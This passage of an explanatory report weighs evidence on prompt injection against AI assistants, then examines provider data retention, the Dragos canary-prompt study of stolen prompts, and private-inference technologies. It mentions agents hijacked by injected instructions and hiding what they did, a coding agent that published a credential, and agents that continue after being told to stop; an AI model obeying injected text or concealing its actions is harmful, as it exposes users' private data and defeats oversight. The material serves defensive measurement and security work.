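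The attempt is certain because the sender admitted it. There is no evidence that any agent complied, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data. The case exposes a weakness in defences that rely on a list of trusted sources, because an owner would naturally put the cloud provider's official tool on that list. A valid certificate proves where a message came from, but not that an agent should obey it. A limit on outgoing connections would have helped more, as long as the address in the prompt was not on the permitted list.

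Reports of financial damage are harder to assess. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach through prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. If the estimate is right, some companies have suffered such breaches, but we can't tell from an average cost how many there were, or how many agents ran over the same period without being breached.

### Why the evidence seems to conflict

A fixed benchmark such as AgentDojo's built-in attacks measures how well a model copes with existing attacks. Because it is cheap and repeatable, a developer can run it after every update to check that old attacks still fail. It is a poor guide to new attacks, because the model may have trained on attacks similar to those in the benchmark. *AutoPI* (2026) describes what such a benchmark measures as robustness to a frozen distribution, which a real attacker has no reason to stick to. In *Adaptive Adversaries*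 (Jain, Hartmann and Li), scoring only the attacker's first turn gives attack success rates of 0 to 1% across 21 scenarios, which would make nearly every defence look good.

An adaptive test measures what a persistent attacker can achieve with a given amount of help. A high attack success rate proves that the defence can be broken, but a low rate shows only that these attackers failed, as Nasr and colleagues stress. The test can also overstate the danger from a stranger who gets no feedback, although a criminal can subscribe to the same product as Maria and practise on their own account first.

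Incident reports cover only harm that somebody noticed, traced to its cause and made public. They miss attacks in which the agent hid what it had done, and such concealment was part of the goal in Gray Swan's contest. The number of reports also depends on how many criminals try prompt injection, and a thief who can buy a stolen password has little reason to learn it.

A made-up example shows how much failure rates can differ for the same product. Suppose its agents perform 10 million tasks a month, and one task in 10,000 contains an injection. Most of the injections are crude, and 1% of them work, so 10 tasks are hijacked, of which users might notice two. The failure rate would be 1% of injections on a fixed benchmark, but one in 5 million tasks based on incident reports. An adaptive attacker who concentrates on a single task might succeed 60% of the time. All three figures would be correct,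 but the first two would understate the risk to a bank with a determined attacker, and the third would overstate it for most other customers.

### What would settle the dispute

Public adaptive tests would help most if organisers fixed the attacker's budget in advance, stating the number of attempts, the model that writes the attacks, how much compute it uses and what feedback it gets. *AutoPI* already reports success as a function of the budget, which is more informative than a single rate. If a new model's curve levelled off at 0.1% after 50 attempts and stayed there through 5,000, even when the strongest available attacker knew the defence fully, that would be good evidence for the optimists. If it kept climbing, as a sceptic would predict, the model would only be increasing the number of attempts an attack needs.

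Such tests need human attackers as well as automated ones, because people found attacks that the automated search by Nasr and colleagues had missed. They also need enough cases to distinguish an attack success rate of 0.1% from one of 5%, and a count of the ordinary tasks the agent still completes. Gray Swan's contest and the earlier public challenge behind *LLMail-Inject* (2025) show that organisers can recruit attackers. Repeating the tests with each new generation of attacking models would show whether defences are improving faster than attacks or only keeping pace.

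Tests can't show how often real attacks succeed. Only providers have the records needed to measure that. They would have to publish the number of confirmed hijackings and the number of tasks in which an agent read outside text while it had access to private data. They would also have to estimate how many hijackings they miss, for instance by planting harmless injections in a sample of tasks and counting how many their monitoring catches. If it catches one in five, the true number of hijackings is about five times the reported number.

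Even with good data, people might still disagree about how reliable a defence needs to be. Suppose one task in a million ends in a hijacking. If Maria's assistant performs 50 tasks a day, she can expect one hijacking about every 55 years, and she might sensibly accept that risk for the time the assistant saves her. A provider whose agents perform 10 million tasks a day can expect ten hijackings a day.

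## Providers' promises not to keep customer data

Even if every injection against Maria's assistant failed, a reseller and a provider would still receive her mail in readable form. The usual protection there is a contract in which the provider promises to delete prompts and answers after processing them and to keep its staff from reading them. The provider may also let auditors check its procedures.

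The reasons to rely on such promises are mostly practical. A contract doesn't change the computation, so it works with every model, including the strongest, and doesn't make the assistant slower or less useful. The developer has to do little more than complete some paperwork and change a setting. The contract also makes a named company answerable in court, and the law sometimes adds further duties. As *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes, mainland China's rules for public AI services limit when a provider may keep records that identify a user and when it may pass users' inputs to others.

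Deletion also limits what an intruder can steal in a later break-in. If Maria's assistant sends 50 requests a day and the provider keeps them for 30 days, an intruder with one hour of access can copy 1,500 requests. If the provider keeps nothing, the intruder can copy only the two or three that arrive during that hour.

A leak at the provider Together AI shows the danger of keeping copies of customers' prompts. Together AI's *Security event* notifies customers that some of their prompts from June and July 2026 had leaked. According to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, the company had collected samples of prompts for software testing and stored them in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository on GitHub, and an intruder downloaded the samples. If the company had not kept the samples, the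 credential would not have exposed customers' prompts.

### What zero data retention covers

Providers call the strictest version of this promise zero data retention, or ZDR. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines it for eligible business customers who connect their own software to its models. OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or answers after processing a request, its staff can't review them, and it trains on business customers' data only if they opt in. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, ZDR has never applied to the consumer versions of ChatGPT.

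Some exceptions exist because a product needs stored data to work. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations, for example, has to store them. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, which summarises OpenAI's documentation, says that stored conversations, uploaded files and batches of requests have their own retention rules. Data that the model sends to an outside tool falls under that tool's policy. If Maria's assistant checks her calendar through another company's connector, that company may keep the query.

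Other exceptions come from the law. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent images of child sexual abuse, so the company keeps images its systems flag, even those from ZDR customers, so that staff can review them.

The largest exception is monitoring for abuse. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required all prompts and answers to be kept for at least 30 days, and longer if needed for a safety investigation or a legal duty, so ZDR was not available for these models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements that companies had already negotiated, and that they could not opt out. Buying the model through a cloud company did not avoid retention either. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered Fable 5 only to customers who agreed to let AWS keep their data and share it with Anthropic.

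Anthropic later relaxed the rule after pushback from businesses, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under its newer terms, Anthropic offers eligible organisations ZDR for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for a limited time, but only in applications they use internally. A developer that sells an email assistant to building firms would probably not qualify. Even at one provider, a prompt's ZDR protection can therefore depend on the model, the feature and the date.

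Even where zero data retention applies, its scope can be unclear. CX Today advises buyers to ask whether it covers logs, metadata and safety signals, who holds the encryption keys, and which countries' authorities could access the servers.

A promise not to keep customer data binds only the company that makes it, which matters when a developer uses a reseller. OpenRouter, a large reseller, forwards requests to many providers. A developer who turns off training in the account settings avoids providers that train on prompts, but not those that store them. To avoid storage as well, the developer has to restrict requests to zero data retention (ZDR) endpoints, where an endpoint is a provider's entry point for one model.

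### The Dragos study

A customer can't see whether a provider has deleted a prompt. HD Moore, the head of research at the industrial security company Dragos, found a way to detect some cases where someone else has read it. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports on about two million prompts, each containing fake secrets, that Dragos sent to widely used AI services from July to November 2026.

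Security researchers call such secrets canary tokens. As KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains, some were web links that nobody had a legitimate reason to open, and others were working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts that recorded every login. Dragos put each secret in only one prompt and noted the model, reseller and privacy setting used. If somebody tried one of the keys weeks later, the researchers could identify the request that had leaked and its privacy setting.

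The researchers also traced the routes that requests took. Each request contained a link to a picture on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the picture revealed its address. When they sent some slightly faulty requests, each company on the route wrapped its own error message around the next company's, which exposed the chain. Several hundred of the roughly 2,000 routes included a system that Dragos couldn't identify.

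The most serious finding was that attackers were stealing prompts from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) dates the earliest breach to mid-July. In the largest, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including requests containing a couple of hundred cloud keys. The attacker tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more secrets and tried to create new users to keep access. One attacker appears to have had access to two of the providers at once, since a single rented server used keys from both almost immediately. The same systems handled real customers' requests, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

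In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

This doesn't prove that the providers broke their promise to delete customer data. An intruder can copy requests as they arrive, even if the provider deletes every prompt on time. Dragos believes this happened in the largest breach, because some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. KBY Technologies cautions that this is Dragos's reading of the pattern, not a confirmed cause.

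On one marketplace for inference, individual sellers offered models at the lowest prices, switched on logging and read what customers sent, all without having to break in. One of them, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in with them. A reseller outside the marketplace had been quietly forwarding some of its customers' requests there, so a developer's requests could reach these sellers without the developer choosing them. That reseller told Dragos it had stopped. Another seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, and Maria would have no way to notice that kind of tampering.

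Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It opened about two-thirds of those in requests marked as ZDR or "no data collection". The same happened when Dragos reached the laboratory's models through American hosting companies.

A provider may have an innocent reason for opening a link in a prompt. On 24 November, the Chinese company MiniMax responded to OpenRouter's findings and said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically opened some of them. Some of these requests had ZDR status, so even by this account, part of a prompt that a customer had marked ZDR was stored in a log. MiniMax deleted the stored links, switched the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed, and reported no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached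 outsiders.

Security scanning is much less likely to explain another of Dragos's observations. Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

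### What planted secrets miss

Dragos's method detects the use of a secret, so it can't detect a thief who only reads the prompts. By the repeated-attempts formula, an attacker who tries only one key in a hundred still has an 87% chance of setting off an alarm after copying 200 prompts. But an attacker who wants client lists and business plans has no reason to try any keys, so planting more of them won't reveal the theft. Now that Dragos has published the method, a careful attacker may also stop trying keys found in prompts.

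The study therefore shows that at least three providers had suffered breaches, but it doesn't show that the others were safe. It also doesn't give a breach rate for the industry, because Dragos tested widely used services rather than a random sample of providers, and the share of prompts that attackers stole depended on how many it sent to each provider and when. A used key is stronger evidence of a breach than an opened link, because scanners open links all the time, while nobody tries an unknown key to someone else's cloud account by accident.

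Developers can use the method without the provider's cooperation. Moore recommends that companies plant such secrets in their own prompts and treat any use of one as a break-in.

### OpenRouter's response

On 22 November, three days after Moore's post, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints and notified every customer who might be affected. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Some endpoints lost their ZDR status only as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of broken promises. OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, and neither company has confirmed that they are the same three that Dragos found.

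Providers faced consequences for breaking their promises only after an outside company found the breaches, which had gone on for months. Three companies then lost a sales channel within days, and an endpoint must now pass a check before it regains ZDR status. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method for regular use and testing whether providers forward requests to others. It links to notices from Novita, Together AI and Phala, which sells private inference, and says that some affected providers have published nothing.

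Customers further down the chain may have even less chance of finding out. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a separate breach in which a security failure at the provider Fireworks AI exposed conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, an application for notes and documents. Notion's users have no contract with Fireworks AI and may never have heard of it.

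Moore advises choosing the providers behind a reseller by name, confirming that the privacy setting changes where requests go, and avoiding reseller marketplaces. Buying directly from the company that runs the model leaves the fewest parties to trust. Atlas Cloud, which resells three MiniMax models, told its users to treat any secret they had sent as exposed and to replace it. That works for a password, but Maria can't replace a customer's letter about a divorce or an unpaid debt.

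Some organisations don't rely on these promises. Hong Kong's government tells its staff not to put classified or personal data into public AI services, and Taiwan's has a similar rule. Organisations can instead run an open model on their own machines. The cheapest complete computer on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams, running a model locally makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

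### Detecting misuse without keeping prompts

Providers also have a legitimate reason to keep prompts, because some misuse is visible only across many requests. The Next Web describes questions that each look like ordinary research but together suggest that somebody is preparing a cyberattack. A provider can filter each request before deleting it, but can't then compare it with later ones. OpenAI has similar concerns about people who repeatedly probe its safeguards or spread their requests over several accounts, and about agents that continue after a user has told them to stop.

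Anthropic's first answer was the 30-day rule. OpenAI chose another in August 2026, when it undertook to keep offering ZDR for its most capable models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two policies as direct rivals. OpenAI's system works as follows:

1. Prompts and answers stay on servers that the customer controls. In a version still under development, OpenAI stores them in encrypted form and only the customer has the keys.
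2. Automated software scans related requests together for signs of misuse.
3. If it finds any, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. Its staff don't get the text, even then.
4. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. It can also choose to show OpenAI the text, for instance to appeal against a restriction.

Such an alert might reveal little. If there were 20 categories and 5 levels of severity, an alert could take 100 forms and carry at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. That is less than a single character of ordinary text, so it couldn't contain a client's name. OpenAI could still learn something from a long series of alerts, such as that a drug company had begun working with dangerous viruses.

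Critics can object that somebody still has to keep the prompts. A scanner can compare this week's requests with last week's only if last week's were stored, and under this system the customer stores them. A developer that used to keep nothing would then have an archive of its users' mail, and would have to guard it as carefully as any provider.

The customer also has to trust the scanner, because its software must read the text to judge it. Holding the keys doesn't let the customer see what that software sends back. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, argues that encryption, together with hardware that can prove which program it is running, would give stronger guarantees than a policy. Tetali also lists software updates among the unsolved problems, and a customer who has checked one version of the scanner can't assume the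 next behaves the same way.

False alarms become harder to settle because OpenAI can decide whether to restrict a customer based on a signal without seeing what caused it. A hospital that wants to prove that an alarm was false may have to disclose the patient records it chose ZDR to protect, which the law may not allow.

People who worry more about misuse than about privacy object that a criminal with a business account would hold the evidence and could decline to share it. Someone who split an attack among accounts at several companies would leave pieces of the evidence in separate stores, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the scanner would connect them.

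Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction with its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in stages from autumn 2026. These combine automated monitoring with the option to keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. Both systems change who holds the record of a conversation afterwards, but the provider can still read the request while the model is answering. Preventing that would require private inference, in which the provider's machines process a request that the provider can't read.

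## Hardware and cryptography that keep data hidden during computation

Private inference lets a customer's software check what a server will do with a prompt before sending it. The provider owns and runs the machine, but the prompt is readable only inside an isolated part of the processor called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

The best argument for private inference is that a promise to keep data private doesn't stop attackers from stealing it. With private inference, the attackers in the Dragos study would have copied encrypted text.

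A court order can also override a provider's promise to keep user data private. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives the example of the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats. A provider can't hand over text it is unable to read.

Providers also have a reason to adopt the technology, because it can hide a model's weights as well as a customer's data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes three parties who need not trust each other: the data owner, the model owner, and the company that runs the machines. It cites research by the think tank RAND, which strongly recommends this protection for models so capable that their theft would be dangerous.

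### One prompt through private inference

*OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open prototype built from processors that anyone can buy. If Maria's assistant used it, a request would go through these steps:

1. When the server starts, software inside the TEE creates two linked keys. The private key never leaves the TEE, and the server gives the public key to anyone who asks.
2. Maria's application asks for an attestation. The server's main processor and its graphics processor (GPU) each produce evidence of what they are running. A verification service, which in the prototype belongs to Intel, checks both and signs a single statement.
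3. The application checks the signature on the statement.
4. It compares the code measurement in the statement with a public log. The measurement is a hash, a kind of checksum for the software that the TEE loaded, and changing one line of that software changes the hash.
5. It checks that the public key it received belongs to the TEE in the statement.
6. It combines this key with a private key of its own to get a secret that only it and the TEE can compute, and encrypts Maria's mail with that secret. The reseller and the provider's other servers pass on text they can't read.
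7. The TEE decrypts the mail, runs the model and encrypts the answer. It wipes the prompt and the key-value cache before the answer leaves.

The fifth step prevents a simple fraud. A dishonest reseller could forward a genuine attestation from a genuine TEE but put its own public key beside it, and Maria's application would then encrypt her mail for the reseller. To stop this, the TEE supplies its public key k when it asks for the attestation. The verification service combines the key with a random number n, and puts

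h = SHA-512(n, k)

in the statement before signing. The application repeats the calculation with the key it received. If the reseller has swapped the key, the result won't equal h.

The log matters because Maria can't tell from a hash alone whether the software is harmless. If applications accept only software listed in a public log, a provider can't secretly run a version that records one customer's mail, because it would have to publish that version where researchers could find it.

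Attestation is slow, but the application can reuse the result for about five minutes. In the prototype, collecting and verifying the evidence took about two seconds, the application's three checks took 1.5 milliseconds, and encryption took less than that. Averaged over 100 requests, attestation adds about 22 milliseconds per request.

The provider could still learn from Maria's internet address that she had sent something. *OpenPcc* therefore sends requests through a relay that another company runs. The relay has access to her address but not the text, and the provider's machines receive neither her name nor her address.

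Data remains exposed until it is encrypted. If the developer's server fetches Maria's mail, assembles the context and then encrypts it, the developer can read the mail even though the reseller and the model's provider can't. To hide the mail from the developer too, Maria's computer would have to do all three steps.

### Inside the processors

A cloud server normally runs many customers' virtual machines under a hypervisor, a program that divides up the hardware and can read all of their memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) remove that access by having the processor encrypt a protected virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. The processor also detects attempts to alter the memory's contents. AMD has a similar technology called SEV-SNP.

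*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a machine proves what it is. The hardware measures the firmware and operating system as the machine starts. The machine then obtains a report of these measurements and passes it to a separate Intel program on the same server, which signs the report with a key that Intel has certified.

Language models run mostly on GPUs, so the protection has to cover GPUs too. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that blocks the rest of the server from reading their memory. At start-up, the GPU creates a signing key and certifies it with another key built into the chip. The virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, which the GPU includes in its signed report so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The verifier compares the firmware measurements in the report with NVIDIA's list of correct values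 and checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of the certificates.

Someone could also intercept data as it travels between chips, so the main processor and the GPU agree on a key and encrypt the data and commands they exchange. A large model needs several GPUs, which constantly exchange partial results over a fast connection called NVLink. GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation can encrypt this traffic too.

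Confidential mode also switches off some tools that engineers use to find out why a model is slow, including fine-grained timers. An attacker could use the same tools to infer something about the data from how long each operation takes.

### Whom the user still has to trust

Maria first has to trust that the chip makers, Intel and NVIDIA, designed the protection correctly and kept their signing keys safe. Researchers with physical access to a server have extracted a chip's signing key, and anyone who does this can forge an attestation for a machine with no protection.

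She also depends on whoever wrote and checked the software inside the TEE, because an attestation identifies the software but doesn't establish that it keeps her data secret. Schambach and colleagues note that administrators of Kubernetes, a program many cloud companies use to manage their servers, can open a command line inside a running virtual machine, even a confidential one. Their system counters this by releasing decryption keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation. *OpenPcc* removes every login from the image, the complete package of software the machine loads. Some commercial services are less strict. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?* found one whose attested images let its operator log in.

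Publishing the source code doesn't fully solve this, because the provider could compile a different version, such as one with a few extra lines that copy the prompts, and an audit of the published code would miss the change. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. A researcher can then read the code, compile it, and compare the file's hash with the one in the attestation.

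Maria's application is another weak point because it performs all the checks. If the provider also writes the application, the provider could release a version that skips them. The checks can also be too lenient. *OpenPcc*'s prototype accepts processors with outdated security firmware, but a bank would probably refuse them.

### Apple, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests that are too complex for the model on an iPhone. At first it ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres, as Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* notes. *OpenPcc* criticises this arrangement because Apple ran the service, made the chips and certified them. An employee who could subvert the certificates would face no check from outside the company.

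Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that it would also run Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says this is the system's first use of another company's data centres. Apple Must's *Apple confirms Private Cloud Compute now works on Google's cloud* reports that the servers combine Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. According to NVIDIA, the GPUs are Blackwells and the models draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini.

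Apple says that its five requirements for the system have not changed:

- The servers keep nothing after answering a request.
- Technical barriers, and not only policies, enforce the guarantees.
- No administrator has special access to a running server.
- An attacker can't single out one person's requests.
- Researchers can verify the software.

The extension spreads trust among more companies. Carroll, the editor of a trade journal, reports that Apple relies on roots of trust from several vendors and keeps a verifiable inventory of the hardware. This should make it harder for any one company, including Apple, to fake a whole server. But the data now passes through chips from more manufacturers, and a serious flaw in one of them might expose it. InfoQ (2026) describes the Google Cloud version as a preview that would expand through the summer, while Apple's own servers kept running.

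Google's Private AI Compute combines AMD's protection with Google's own AI chips. *OpenPcc* is inconsistent about whether Google vouches for its own hardware. The text says that it does, as Apple does, but the accompanying table gives Google the top score for having a separate party do so. AMD vouches for part of the system, so the two roles are probably only partly separate.

WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption keeps Meta from reading messages. A user who wants a summary of a long group chat has to send the messages to a model, and running that model on an ordinary server would undo that protection. Meta built Private Processing to address this. The user's phone checks the server's measurement against a ledger that another company keeps.

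Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs presents a reference design, not a service. It distinguishes two arrangements. In one, the service provider decrypts the prompt and then passes it to the TEE. This may protect the model's weights, but the provider can read the prompt. In the other, only the TEE can decrypt the prompt. Both could be called "confidential inference", so a buyer should ask where the prompt is decrypted.

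OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the company is still building the computing capacity it needs and has given no date for a general release. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), adds that OpenAI has not published a price. The pilot complements Private Safety Processing, the company's system for detecting misuse without keeping prompts. OpenAI may later extend the idea to consumers, since one of its job advertisements describes using TEEs in ChatGPT and future devices to keep data private "even from OpenAI".

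The table shows how much of each design outsiders can inspect. The entries for Apple's original system, Google and Anthropic follow *OpenPcc*'s review of public material.

| Design | State | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, own data centres | In use | Software images and part of the source code, but not enough to rebuild the images |
| Apple on Google Cloud | Preview in summer 2026 | Apple promises the same transparency and planned an updated security guide for later in 2026 |
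| Google Private AI Compute | In use | Neither source code nor images |
| Meta Private Processing | In use | Measurements in an outside ledger |
| Anthropic and Pattern Labs | Reference design | The design paper only |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Small pilot | Attestations, according to OpenAI |
| *OpenPcc* | Research prototype | All source code, with reproducible builds |

*OpenPcc* reviewed large companies' designs and found that none let an outsider verify every step from source code to running server. Apple comes closest. A researcher who suspects its servers of logging prompts can take apart the published image to check, though this is slow.

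### What the protection costs

A provider that loses half its speed to private inference has to buy twice as many processors, so the technology's future depends heavily on its overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured that overhead by running the same workloads with confidential mode on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Confidential mode reduced the number of tokens per second by about 1 to 3% with well-configured software and by 30 to 40% with stock software. Training took 10 to 13% longer, or 24% longer with a compact 8-bit number format.

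Where does a loss of 40% come from, if the GPU calculates just as fast in both modes? To produce one token, the main processor has to order the GPU to perform many small operations, such as multiplying by one layer's weights. Asad and Grunseid built a simplified version of this step with about 181 orders, and measured how long it took in microseconds:

| How the main processor submits the operations | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
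|---|---|---|
| Singly | 2,644 | 6,358 |
| Captured together | 2,500 | 2,589 |

Each command from the main processor takes about 3.5 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, because it then has to go through an encrypted channel. When the software captures the whole sequence of commands in advance, the processor can start it with a single command, and the overhead of confidential mode falls from 140% to 4%.

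The extra 12 microseconds per order add up to about 2,200 microseconds for 181 orders, but the step took 3,700 microseconds longer, so something else must account for the other 40% of the gap. Asad and Grunseid also call the fully captured step an unrealistic floor, because real serving programs can't capture everything. vLLM, a widely used serving program, splits the sequence at every attention layer and still sends about 185 orders per step. Its output on a small model fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

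Stock software also slows down in confidential mode because the GPU has to wait while the server copies each finished token back to the main processor. In normal mode, the GPU starts on the next token during the copy. Moving the copying to a separate worker fixed this and, together with other changes, cut the loss on a single GPU to below 1%. These changes were not yet standard in the main serving programs, so a provider that only switches on confidential mode may still see the 30 to 40% loss.

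Software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. On a model with 229 billion weights, the slowdown was about 3% with eight GPUs and 1.5% with four, which exchange less data. Four GPUs also delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so using more GPUs than a model needs is wasteful with or without encryption.

The 1 to 3% loss applies to long answers. For prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss was about 1% when the model wrote 2,048 tokens but 14% when it wrote 256. Reading the prompt requires a burst of traffic between GPUs, which takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. Maria's assistant reads 10,000 tokens and writes a short summary. The closest tests, with about 8,000 tokens in and 256 out, showed losses of 8 to 13%, though they used somewhat slower settings than recommended.

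Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead. They publish the unflattering results too, and their comparison is careful, changing only the confidential setting. But they assumed the security and didn't measure the overhead of attestation or of starting the protected machine.

Results on older hardware are less favourable. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a single H100 rented from Google Cloud. With confidential computing on, throughput fell by 15.0% for the smaller model and 17.5% for the larger. (They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the confidential result instead of the normal one.) The first token took 22 to 28% longer to arrive, and the larger model reached its limit at about 32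 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, advise reserving 15 to 25% more capacity. They ran their tests with Secure Boot switched off, although a careful provider would keep it on to check that a machine starts only approved software.

In other tests, performance depended heavily on the set-up. Schambach and colleagues, some of whom also work for a vendor, measured performance losses of 35 to 63% on an H200. The losses were greatest when the server handled one request at a time. *OpenPcc*'s prototype, on an H100, typically generated tokens only about 4% more slowly than an unprotected server with the same architecture.

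A provider that needs 100 GPUs without protection would need about 103 with a 3% loss, 121 with 17.5% and 154 with 35%. A hospital might be willing to pay for the extra 54, but a reseller that competes on price probably wouldn't.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust a chip. The server computes directly on encrypted data and returns an encrypted result that only the customer can read.

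A toy version works with single digits. Suppose that Maria wants a server to add 3 and 4 without learning either. Her secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a digit, she adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 1,001:

- 3 becomes 3 + 20 + 7,007 = 7,030.
- 4 becomes 4 + 50 + 4,004 = 4,058.

The server adds the two encrypted numbers and returns 11,088. Maria divides this by 1,001, which leaves a remainder of 77, and takes the last digit, 7. The method works because a sum of multiples of 1,001 is still a multiple of 1,001, and the same is true of multiples of 10. Anyone could guess the key with numbers this small, so real systems use vastly larger ones.

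Multiplication is harder because the random parts multiply as well. If the server multiplies 7,030 by 4,058, Maria should get 2, the last digit of 3 × 4. But the two encrypted numbers leave remainders of 23 and 54 when divided by her key, 1,001, and 23 × 54 = 1,242, which is larger than the key. When she divides the server's result by 1,001, the remainder is 241, so she reads 1 instead of 2. A larger key would allow a few multiplications before this happened.

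A language model performs long chains of multiplications, so a real scheme needs very large numbers and a slow procedure that reduces the accumulated randomness during the computation. Ordinary models also use functions that are neither sums nor products, for instance to turn scores into probabilities. The server has to approximate these functions with sums and products, which takes more time and can make the answers less accurate.

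The result is far too slow for Maria. *OpenPcc* cites a speed of about 0.2 tokens per second for THOR, a 2025 system that uses a GPU. This matches THOR's published result of ten minutes for 128 tokens, but that test used BERT, which has only about 110 million weights and analyses text rather than writing it. Even at this speed, reading Maria's 10,000 tokens would take 14 hours. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the technique was not mature enough for AI inference at the scale and speed that services need.

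Specialised chips and better algorithms may narrow the speed gap, and some uses can tolerate the delay. A clinic that wants to classify a few hundred short records overnight with a small model might accept slower processing for a guarantee that rests on mathematics. That guarantee covers only secrecy, so the customer can't tell from an encrypted answer whether the server ran the right model unless the system adds a separate proof.

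### Splitting data between companies

Secure multiparty computation divides the data among several companies so that none of them can read it alone. Suppose that Maria wants the total of two invoices, for 1,200 and 850 euros. She splits each amount into two random-looking shares that add up to it, ignoring anything above the last four digits:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of 1,200 | 7,350 | 3,850 |
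| Shares of 850 | 2,600 | 8,250 |
| Sum of the shares | 9,950 | 2,100 |

Each company adds its own shares and sends her the sum. She adds 9,950 and 2,100 to get 12,050, then drops the leading digit to get the correct total, 2,050. On their own, each company's shares are random numbers that reveal nothing about the invoices.

The companies can add secret numbers without communicating, but to multiply them they have to exchange messages. A language model needs billions of multiplications, many of which depend on earlier results, so the companies spend much of their time sending data and waiting for replies. *PUMA* (Dong et al., 2023) took about five minutes to produce one token with a model of seven billion weights. Later systems that use GPUs are faster, but according to *OpenPcc*, their overhead still keeps them out of commercial services. The recent system SPRINT combines this method with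 added random noise, and users have to retrain the model before running it.

The security depends on the companies not comparing their shares. If they have the same owner, or a court can order both to cooperate, the protection disappears. Maria would also find it hard to verify that they are independent, since an attestation can't show that two firms never talk to each other. The method is most convincing when the parties are rivals, such as two banks that want to search their combined records for fraud without showing each other their own records.

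### Running the model on the user's own device

The simplest way to hide data from a provider is not to send it. If Maria runs the model on her laptop, she has no reseller, attestation or contract to check.

Small models are fast enough for this. Apple reported in 2024 that its model of about three billion weights produced 30 tokens per second on an iPhone 15 Pro, several times faster than most people read. The limit for larger models is usually memory. To produce a token, an ordinary model has to read all its weights, so the speed can't exceed

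memory bandwidth / size of the weights.

A model with eight billion weights, stored in half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes. A laptop that can read 120 gigabytes per second can therefore produce at most 30 tokens per second. A model with 400 billion weights would take up 200 gigabytes, which is more memory than most laptops have, and a laptop with enough memory but the same read speed would take well over a second per token. Models that use only some of their weights for each token are faster, but the device still has to store them all.

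Quality is therefore the main objection. A small model may be good enough to summarise Maria's mail and still fail at a difficult contract or a long programming task. Apple built Private Cloud Compute for the requests its on-device models can't handle. The most capable models are also unavailable for home use because their owners don't release the weights.

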